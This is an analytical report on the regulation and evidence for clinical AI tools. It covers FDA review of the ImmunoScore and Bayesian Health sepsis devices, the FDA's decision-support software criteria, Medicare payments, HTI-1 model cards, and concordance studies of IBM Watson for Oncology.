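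Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues at Prenosis and its partner hospitals described the tool and its testing in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, published in *NEJM AI* in November 2024. They left out treatments and subjective judgements because these vary between hospitals and clinicians. That choice avoids much of the leakage that undermined version 1 of Epic's model. However, the tool runs only after a clinician orders a blood culture, so it can help doctors assess sepsis they already suspect but cannot alert them to cases they have not considered.

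The researchers enrolled patients between 2017 and 2022 and trained the model on 2,366 of them. They tested it on 393 more from the same hospitals and on 698 from three hospitals, in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan, that had supplied no training data. They had planned a single validation group from both old and new hospitals but split it at the FDA's direction. Clinicians reviewed the charts to decide which patients had met the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC was 0.80 at the original hospitals and 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86) at the new ones.

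| Risk band | Patients at the new hospitals | Had sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 6 (18.2%) |

The low band is probably the most useful. It held a third of the patients and only 7 of the 151 sepsis cases, so a low score gives a doctor some reason to look for another explanation. The high band is less informative because it held 40% of the patients, and their 37% rate of sepsis is not far above the 22% rate for the whole group. A hospital that counted high and very high scores as positive would catch 82% of cases with a PPV of 40%.

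Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the doctor first assessed them. The AUROC was 0.84 for recognising those patients and 0.76 for predicting which of the others would develop sepsis later. The ImmunoScore is therefore closer to a diagnostic test than to a forecast. The software could also use results that arrived up to three and a half hours after the culture order, a long wait when the guideline gives doctors one to three hours to start antibiotics.

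Prenosis employees developed the algorithm and co-wrote the paper, and the company funded part of the work alongside several federal agencies, so the test was external but not independent. The analysis excluded about 7% of eligible patients because they lacked the necessary results. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the score changed anyone's treatment.

### The rules for every later sepsis tool

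The ImmunoScore had no predicate, so the FDA (2024) had to define a new type of device, a "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". Several of the special controls in its order would have exposed the problems with version 1 of Epic's model before hospitals installed it.

The company must test its software on patients representative of those it will be used on, with data of the quality hospitals produce in practice. It must give a clinical justification for its ground truth, the standard for deciding who had sepsis, and describe how reviewers applied it. A developer that relied on billing codes would have to defend that choice. Results must include measures such as sensitivity, specificity and PPV, with separate figures for each study site and for relevant demographic groups. Training and test data must be distinct. The order does not require them to come from different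 hospitals, although the FDA asked Prenosis for that.

The controls also require the company to show how the software behaves when inputs are slightly wrong or missing, and to check that clinicians can use it and interpret its output correctly. The label must summarise the development data and validation results, and identify any groups or situations in which the tool may underperform. It must also warn users not to rely on the output alone or use it to track a patient's response to treatment.

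After launch, the company must follow a performance plan that requires it to monitor accuracy in real use, look for the causes of any change, assess how the change affects safety, and tell users how the tool is currently performing. The company can meet this last requirement without publishing the figures, so a hospital that has not yet bought the software may never see them.

The order sets no minimum accuracy and does not require evidence that patients do better. It also does not require a company to count only the warnings that came before a doctor acted, the test that version 1 failed badly. The company must have clinically justified goals for its validation study, but the order does not specify what happens if the device misses them, a question the FDA faced with Bayesian Health.

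### From TREWS to the Bayesian device

Suchi Saria, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, led development of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, and founded Bayesian Health to sell it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an early user, a 285-bed community hospital. There, TREWS replaced an alert that popped up whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and a sign of organ dysfunction.

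According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the company applied for clearance in March 2025 and received it on 30 April 2026. The cleared product uses 115 items from the record, including medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, the kind of information that Prenosis left out. It monitors every adult from arrival in the emergency department until discharge, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and recalculates a patient's risk within an hour of new data arriving. If the risk is high enough, it displays "Sepsis Risk High" with a summary of the contributing factors.

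In a summary that the FDA (2026) published with the clearance letter, the company argues that both products help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis, and that the differences between them raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The second claim is debatable. A doctor has to order the predicate, ImmunoScore, so it interrupts nobody, while the new device monitors the whole hospital and can raise false alarms about patients no one was worried about. That alert burden may be the new device's main risk.

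### The missed criterion

Bayesian tested the device on 7,732 consecutive encounters at four hospitals. Software first set aside patients with no sign of infection and sepsis-related organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the remaining charts and a sample of those set aside, without knowing how the software had classified them. In total, 233 encounters (3%) counted as sepsis.

The device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis within 24 hours of onset, an agreement of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It left 6,715 of the 7,499 other encounters unflagged, an agreement of 89.5%. The FDA uses the term "agreement" because the device is compared with reviewers' opinions, but the figures correspond to sensitivity and specificity. The study required in advance that the lower end of each confidence interval exceed 80%. The device easily met this criterion for encounters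 without sepsis but missed it for those with sepsis, where the lower end was 74.2%.

It also raised 1,895 flags in all, since one patient can have several. Only 221 of those were for a patient with sepsis and came at about the right time, a PPV of 11.7%. The result is better when counted by patient, with 185 flagged correctly and 784 wrongly, or about one in five correct.

According to the summary, "the totality of device performance", including the figures for individual flags, supported clearance despite the missed criterion. Its main argument is that the two devices are used on populations with different sepsis prevalence. The ImmunoScore's patients were already suspected of having sepsis, and 22% had it, while the Bayesian device monitors all patients. If the ImmunoScore had been used on a population with 3% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV at the high band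 and above would have dropped from 40% to about 7%. So Bayesian's PPV of 11.7% does not show that its device is worse than the ImmunoScore.

It also does not show that the device is better. Most of Bayesian's 7,499 patients without sepsis were not ill enough for anyone to order a blood culture, and a device can easily avoid flagging such patients.

Low prevalence explains the low PPV but not the missed criterion, because sensitivity depends only on the patients who have sepsis. It could still matter indirectly. Cases that no doctor has yet suspected may be harder to detect than those in the ImmunoScore study. Low prevalence can also leave a study with few cases, which widens the confidence interval. With 233 cases, the device needed to catch about 198, or 85%, to clear the 80% bar. But its sensitivity was 79.4%, so a larger study with the same sensitivity would have failed too.

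There is still a reasonable case for clearance. The device fell about 13 patients short of a demanding target when tested on consecutive patients against physicians' judgement, which is a harder test than many companies choose. It supplements ordinary care, and refusing it would have left hospitals with software that no regulator had examined. Epic's version 2 allows a rough comparison, because about 3% of visits at Mass General Brigham also involved sepsis. Version 2 flagged 21% of visits there and caught 82% of cases, while Bayesian's device flagged about 13% in its own study and caught 79%. The two studies used different definitions and time windows, so the gap may not be real, but the device looks comparable to what hospitals already use.

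The argument against the decision is that researchers set criteria in advance to stop anyone from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the data. Here the company fell back on the figures for individual flags, for which the summary gives no pre-set criterion. The ImmunoScore makes one prediction per patient, so it has no directly equivalent figures for comparison. A main target has little force if a company can miss it and still succeed on the totality of the evidence.

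Timing is a larger problem, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset. Some of the 185 successes may therefore have come after the patient already had sepsis. The summary does not give the number that came before onset, or before a clinician ordered the first test or antibiotic. Yet the company promotes the device for its early warning. In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, it calls its platform the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion, and the article gives a lead of up to 48 hours. A company executive adds that "missing a single case is catastrophic", but the device missed 48 of 233 cases in the company's own test.

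The FDA's decision is defensible on accuracy alone, since a shortfall of this size would not make an advisory tool dangerous. The missing timing data are harder to excuse, because the FDA was comparing a tool for confirming suspected sepsis with one sold to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it.

### Where the 18% comes from

The best-known claim for the product is that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. Healthcare Dive's report on the clearance quoted the company as saying this. The FDA did not base the clearance on this figure, and the published summary contains no mortality data.

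The figure comes from a study of TREWS that Roy Adams, Saria and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before staff started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. That implies death rates of roughly 14.3% and 17.6%. Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022), which adds that several of the researchers had financial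 ties to Bayesian Health.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study has no group without TREWS and cannot show what happens when a hospital installs it. At most, it shows the value of responding to an alert quickly rather than slowly or not at all.

Even that reading is uncertain, because the quick responses were not randomized. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons may also have affected who survived. Suppose one patient arrives with a fever, a cough and low blood pressure, and another with confusion and vague stomach pain. The first patient's doctor finds the alert easy to believe and confirms it within minutes. The second patient's doctor suspects a stroke and leaves the alert alone. If patients with vague symptoms are more likely to die whatever the software does, the promptly confirmed group will do better even if the alerts are useless. This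 is called confounding, where a third factor influences both the response and the outcome. Confounding is plausible here because a 2018 study by Filbin and colleagues, which Bhargava and colleagues cite, found that presenting symptoms independently predict death in septic shock.

Other differences could also make TREWS look better. A ward with enough nurses, for example, may answer alerts faster and give better care in general. Some could make it look worse, because doctors tend to hurry to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die. The adjustment accounts for what is in the record, such as vital signs and existing illnesses, but not for a doctor's reasons for doubting an alert or how busy the ward was that night. The Hopkins team knew that responses followed a pattern, and *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021)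 examines what influenced them.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the published version of that adoption study, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, as in the New York data, antibiotics would have to arrive about six hours sooner to account for a fall in mortality from 17.6% to 14.3%. Fluids and closer monitoring may explain some of the rest, but confounding probably does too.

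Later accounts tend to drop the careful wording. CIDRAP left out the three-hour condition and placed the 18% next to a total of more than 764,000 encounters, although the comparison involved fewer than 7,000 patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary that contrasts TREWS favourably with Epic's model, calls the study a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Its broader point is that TREWS benefited because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. This is plausible, but an observational comparison of fast and slow responders cannot establish it.

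The result also comes from the hospitals of the university that built the system. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch team's attempt to use the TREWScore, an earlier predictor of septic shock, elsewhere. The team ran into differences in the patients, the available data and how to define the outcome. Bayesian's four-hospital study partly answers that concern for the newer device, but only on accuracy.

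### Medicare pays extra

Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis. To avoid discouraging new technology, it offers temporary add-on payments for new, costly products that substantially improve care. Since the 2021 fiscal year, products in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices programme have not had to meet the requirement of substantial improvement. The FDA grants breakthrough status based on a device's promise, often long before the main evidence is available. Bayesian received it in 2023.

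Bayesian Health presented its clearance as a route to this payment. Medicare had made approval conditional on FDA authorisation by 1 May 2026, and the clearance came one day before that deadline. The payment is at most $61.84 per case for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). In the same rule, Medicare set the maximum for another AI product at 65% of its average cost. If the same share applies here, the Bayesian device costs a hospital about $95 per case.

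Most commenters supported the proposal, but some raised concerns about the device's performance. Medicare replied that a breakthrough device did not have to prove substantial clinical improvement, so it never assessed the 18% claim. In the same rule, it refused extra payment for Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug that had come through the ordinary route, because it could not determine that the drug was a substantial improvement. The application for the sepsis device described software that predicts sepsis within the next four days, but the FDA cleared it only for predictions within 24 hours.

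Medicare has closed this route. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026), a summary of the rule, reports that all applicants for the 2028 fiscal year onwards must show substantial clinical improvement. The agency said it had become concerned about how little it evaluated breakthrough products. A company that applied next year with only an accuracy study of its sepsis tool would find it much harder to qualify.

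### What randomised trials have found

A randomised trial could show whether a sepsis alert saves lives. Researchers have run several, but none of those described here tested the ImmunoScore or the Bayesian device.

The older studies tested rule-based alerts. A typical rule triggers an alert when a patient has two of four signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast pulse. Saria told Scientific American that many patients meet this rule during an ordinary hospital stay. Downing and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 1,123 ward patients who met modified criteria for severe sepsis to an alert group or a control group, and staff saw alerts only for the first. Within three hours, 35% of the alert group and 37% of the control group had a new antibiotic order. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

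Yaseen Arabi and colleagues had a better result in a much larger trial, which introduced electronic screening to 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals in random order until every ward had it. The software alerted staff when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse could apply this rule by hand. Among about 60,000 patients, screening reduced the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Screened wards also had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause. Screened patients came later on average than unscreened ones, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for other changes over time. The trial is still far stronger evidence about deaths than the TREWS comparison.

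The trials of machine-learned alerts have been small or have measured outcomes other than death. Shimabukuro and colleagues randomly assigned 142 patients in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, and reported that 9.0% of the alert group died in hospital, compared with 21.3% of the control group. That is a difference of about ten deaths, and people connected with the software's developer took part in the study. No larger trial has found an effect that large, and chance probably explains part of it.

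A trial at one centre in Thailand randomly assigned clusters of patients to a machine-learned alert or to usual emergency care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, only three of which looked at more than accuracy, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% in the other group. At three hours the gap was about 5.5 points. If the alert brought antibiotics forward by an hour for the extra 8% of patients, the New York estimate would imply a fall of only about 0.3% in the group's odds of death, which is too small for any single-centre trial to detect.

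The design of the Cleveland trial of Epic's alert would suit Bayesian's device. A hospital that already runs the software could hide its flags for a random half of patients and compare deaths in the two groups. This would test the effect of the flags rather than the effect of having a doctor who answers them quickly.

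## The FDA's line between decision support and medical device

Prenosis and Bayesian Health submitted their sepsis tools for FDA review, but Epic's model reached hundreds of hospitals without it. Part of the reason is the exemption that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act.

The Act excludes five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. Four are low-risk functions such as hospital administration, keeping electronic patient records and displaying data. The fifth is clinical decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA judges each function separately, so a prediction model can be regulated as a device even when the hospital record system that contains it is not.

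### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them and gives dozens of examples. It is not binding, so a developer may defend a different reading of the statute.

To meet Criterion 1, software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. A tool that takes a radiologist's written report of low bone density and lists possible follow-up steps meets the criterion, but one that examines a picture of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant does not. Every AI product that reads mammograms or photographs of moles is therefore a device, however well it explains its results. Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern.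 A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.

Criterion 2 requires the software to work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline. A tool that uses a potassium level from the record meets this criterion. In 2022 the FDA described patient information as information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for an FDA town hall, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that information outside this description can now qualify if accepted sources support its relevance. They give the example of a heart-risk predictor that fails because it uses genetic variants with no established link to its recommendation.

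Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients, such as a program that calculates a diabetic person's insulin dose, does not meet the criterion. Software for professionals meets it when it offers options, such as a list of approved asthma drugs for a doctor to choose from, but not when it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", because the FDA thinks that replaces the doctor's judgement.

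Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently check the basis of a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language. A tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets this criterion if it identifies the guideline it uses and shows how the patient matches it.

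The FDA's example of a failure on this point is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance, it fails because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Complexity alone does not disqualify a tool. At the webinar transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's digital health centre, said that even deep neural networks could qualify.

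The government can bring an exempt function back under device law only by issuing a formal order, after public comment, finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and again in 2019, and received 67 sets of comments on the 2019 version. In that version it proposed not to enforce device rules against some lower-risk tools, but it dropped the proposal from the final guidance of September 2022. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggested in *FDA Releases Significantly Revised Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) that concern about models built into health records may have been the reason.

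The 2022 guidance was strict about software that gives one answer, because the agency thought automation bias was more likely when software offered "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options" (FDA, 2022). Software that "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" also failed Criterion 3, so it counted as a medical device. Under a separate policy, the agency left alone simple calculators that clinicians already used routinely, such as one for body mass index.

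In the revision of 6 January 2026, the FDA kept the rule that a specific output fails Criterion 3, but added that "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, it "intends to exercise enforcement discretion". Such a tool is still legally a device, but the FDA does not expect its developer to seek clearance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, calls the changes to this criterion perhaps the most significant in the revision, "but also a bit confusing".

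Faruq and Deoras paired tools that the FDA would now leave alone with similar ones that it would still regulate.

| The FDA would leave this alone | The FDA would still regulate this | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Independent review |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Images and signals |
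| Drafts a report with a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Images and signals |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Does this for acute back pain after an injury | Independent review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Independent review |

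The cardiovascular and transplant predictors in the left-hand column would have failed Criterion 3 under the 2022 text, with no such leniency. The FDA went further with one cancer tool and moved it into the exempt category. In 2022 it said that software naming a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy was a device. Its exempt examples now include a tool that uses the same information to tell a doctor that the patient is in the approved population for a particular chemotherapy drug. The new wording ties the output to the drug's official label, but the doctor may see little difference.

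The weak point of the new policy is the condition that only one option is clinically appropriate. Initially, the developer, or sometimes the software, decides whether that condition is met. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Its user could not tell whether the tool had correctly ruled out the alternatives or wrongly dismissed them.

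The FDA also now considers urgency only under Criterion 4, whereas in 2022 software for time-critical decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. It moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4 and dropped the sentence about single outputs, then reissued the document on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to urgency. Its remaining concern is that in an emergency "there is not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information". Both versions cite the same 2004 conference paper for this, and Cooley objects that the agency offers no other support. The change does not help emergency alarms, because enforcement discretion covers only software that passes the independent-review test in Criterion 4.

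The FDA did not ask for public comment on the revision. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual, since the changes were more than minor. The document's revision history refers to the agency's Level 2 procedures, which cover existing practices and minor changes. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

On 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). In that document, an international forum of device regulators asked developers to show that the software's output was linked to the condition, that the software computed that output correctly, and that it served its purpose in the intended patients. The withdrawal is hard to interpret because the reissued decision support guidance still lists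 the document among the policies the FDA intends to follow and links to the forum's copy.

### A sepsis predictor inside a health record

Epic's sepsis model uses the vital signs and laboratory results in the record, so whether it meets Criterion 1 depends on how often staff measure the patient. In 2026 the FDA added that vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters "generally do not, by themselves, constitute a pattern". But it also lists as a device any software that analyses hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings from the record to detect deterioration. The model probably meets the criterion for a ward patient whose nurse checks vital signs every few hours, but probably not for an intensive care patient. Laboratory results and age are ordinary medical information, so they cause no problem under Criterion 2.

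Epic's model fails Criterion 3 because a score for one named disease is a specific diagnostic output. It also fails the independent review criterion if the decision is urgent, as it usually is with sepsis. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses patient information "to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. The revision loosened the treatment of single answers but left this example unchanged. On the FDA's reading, the model is therefore a device and does not qualify for enforcement discretion.

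A vendor's best counter-argument is that its tool is not "time-critical". At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether a developer could avoid that label by predicting further ahead, so that doctors had time to check the reasoning. O'Leary replied that the FDA had set no single cut-off, because urgency depends on the condition and the setting. In the officials' 2026 example, software that gives a 24-hour warning of a cardiovascular event is regulated. None of the guidance's examples covers a tool that predicts sepsis several days ahead.

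Little is publicly known about how the FDA treats the models already in use. After the 2022 guidance, an article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke"* reported that neither Epic nor Cerner, another large records company, had FDA clearance for its sepsis tool. At the webinar, a caller asked whether uncleared tools already on the market would get a grace period. O'Leary did not offer one, and said that the law had applied since 2016, that the guidance had not turned any product into a device, and that a worried developer should "open a dialogue" with the agency.

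Sepsis alerts stayed in routine use. When the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore in 2024, there was still no public record of the agency acting against a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool, or of a hospital switching one off for legal reasons. Epic's model probably still had no clearance in 2026, since CIDRAP reported Bayesian Health's claim that its own early-warning device was the first to be cleared. The FDA may have raised the matter privately with vendors, and it does not normally publish such discussions. The agency has stated its rule twice but has not visibly enforced it against the most widely used products.

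### The disclosure rule for health-record vendors

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, covers these built-in models whether or not they are devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems. HTI-1 required vendors to start disclosing facts about the predictive tools they supply with those systems by the end of 2024.

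The HTI-1 rule applies to technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), vendors don't have to include such tools, but must make disclosures about them if they do. The disclosures cover who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data went into training and testing, and whether it uses demographic information, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Clinicians must be able to open a plain-language version within the record system.

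HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy, but for a hospital considering a sepsis model that the FDA has not reviewed, this "model card" may be the only evidence that federal law requires the vendor to provide. It could have been useful in 2017, when hospitals were licensing version 1 of Epic's model, because its description of the training data would have shown that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes.

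In late December 2025 the office proposed abolishing the cards. The proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that one of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, reports that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Vendors had been under the requirement for only about a year, which left little time to demonstrate such utility. BHM's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT* gives an estimated saving of 1.4 million compliance hours for the whole proposal, and the cards account for only part of that.

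Comments closed on 27 February 2026. In a letter dated that day, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. In late August ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal, so the disclosure requirement remained in force. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the requirement will end on the day the new rule takes effect if ONC finalises the change as proposed.

### The arguments over unreviewed tools

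Industry's main objection to the 2022 guidance was legal. The Act's four criteria do not mention urgency or the number of options a tool must offer. The FDA inferred conditions on both from the phrase "supporting or providing recommendations" and from the requirement for independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought these conditions went beyond the statute and held back useful software.

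There was also a clinical objection. The law firm Sidley pointed out in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that a tool with good grounds for one diagnosis might have to add unlikely ones to avoid regulation, which could do more harm than good. This is a strong argument, because adding unlikely diagnoses doesn't help doctors. The 2026 revision removes the incentive to add them and lets developers of low-risk tools reach clinicians without paying for a review that might add little.

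The revision does less for clarity. Developers who rely on enforcement discretion have only a non-binding document as assurance. The FDA issued and corrected that document within one month and can change it again.

Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, argues that the revision lets more sophisticated software run without oversight as long as it avoids real-time urgency and its recommendations are explained well enough. The post adds that the quality of explanations will vary. The exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice a bad one. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model gives reason to doubt this. Hospital administrators could see its full formula, yet it took a study of thousands of hospital stays to show how many cases it missed. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have discovered that, even with plenty of time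 and a good explanation.

FDA review would not have guaranteed a better model. The agency cleared Bayesian's device even though it had missed its main target in a study, a result outsiders know about because the FDA published a summary. Developers of exempt tools do not have to give the FDA such a study or report failures, and the agency does not intend to enforce those requirements for tools under enforcement discretion. As a result, neither side can say how often unreviewed tools harm patients.

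## IBM Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, which is riskier than warning a nurse about possible sepsis. IBM built the original Watson to answer quiz questions, and it won the American television show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2012, IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for the center's specialists to train a version of the system to advise on cancer. Commercial use began around 2015.

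The fullest account of the product is a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. By then more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Only two American hospitals had adopted it, and IBM was doing more business in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. IBM's commercials for Watson featured Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and a sales representative said the oncology system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

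### What the hospitals were buying

A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The software sorted the possible treatments into three groups: green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. It also supplied supporting journal articles.

Watson's treatment rankings came from the Sloan Kettering doctors, who decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow. IBM had loaded nearly 15 million pages of text by December 2015, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*, but the literature search only found background reading for the doctors' choice. The articles made it look as though the software had read the research and drawn a conclusion.

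Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology mainly on hypothetical patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that one or two specialists for each type of cancer had devised these "synthetic" cases. In July 2017 there were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Sloan Kettering had started with historical records but had a decent reason to switch, since old records reflect old standards of care and cancer treatment changes quickly. As a result, the software learned what a few doctors in New York preferred, not which patients had lived longer on which drugs.

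Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, acknowledged "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience where trials were lacking. STAT's reporters watched his colleagues decide what the software should suggest when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them pointed out that, without evidence, nobody knew whether an option belonged in green, but they had to pick a colour anyway. A doctor in Bangkok would see the same green for a guess as for a treatment that large trials supported.

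Many customers misunderstood this. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". IBM's executives encouraged this misunderstanding. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, said that the sheer amount of data removed any bias, although IBM later claimed she had meant Watson in general. In 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president above her, said the system had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results.

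### Agreement with the tumour board

Nearly all the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from concordance studies, which measured how often the software agreed with a tumour board. A tumour board is a group of specialists, typically surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, who meet to decide a patient's treatment. Researchers entered the details of patients the board had discussed and checked which colour Watson gave the board's chosen treatment. Green or orange usually counted as agreement.

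Agreement between doctors and Watson varied widely by country and cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports rates of 93% for breast cancer, 96.4% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer at Manipal Hospitals in India. The same paper gives an overall rate of 81% for past cases in a Thai study, ranging from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% for 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital. In an unpublished Danish test, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that includes oncology at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet, said the system put too much weight on American studies.

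*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine non-randomised studies from China, India and South Korea. It reported 82% agreement between Watson and clinicians, which falls to 53% if only treatments Watson marked green ("recommended") are counted. Seven of the studies, covering 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown.

| Watson's rating of the board's choice | Patients | Share |
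|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

In the top row, the board had already chosen what Watson would have recommended, so the software could not have improved those patients' treatment. Any patient it helped by changing a decision would be in one of the lower rows, but the 276 patients in the last two lower its score, and a score of 100% would mean that Watson never gave a tumour board any new advice.

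The third row could matter most to patients. For one patient in ten, either the boards gave a treatment they should have avoided, or Watson would have advised doctors against a reasonable one. A concordance study cannot show which, because it compares two opinions and does not track patients' outcomes.

Disagreement between Watson and local doctors is just as hard to interpret, because these studies largely measured how closely a hospital's practice resembled practice in New York. Researchers in South Korea found that the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson suggested most often. In China, cost was the main reason for disagreement. High agreement may likewise mean only that local doctors follow American guidelines, as they do in Taiwan.

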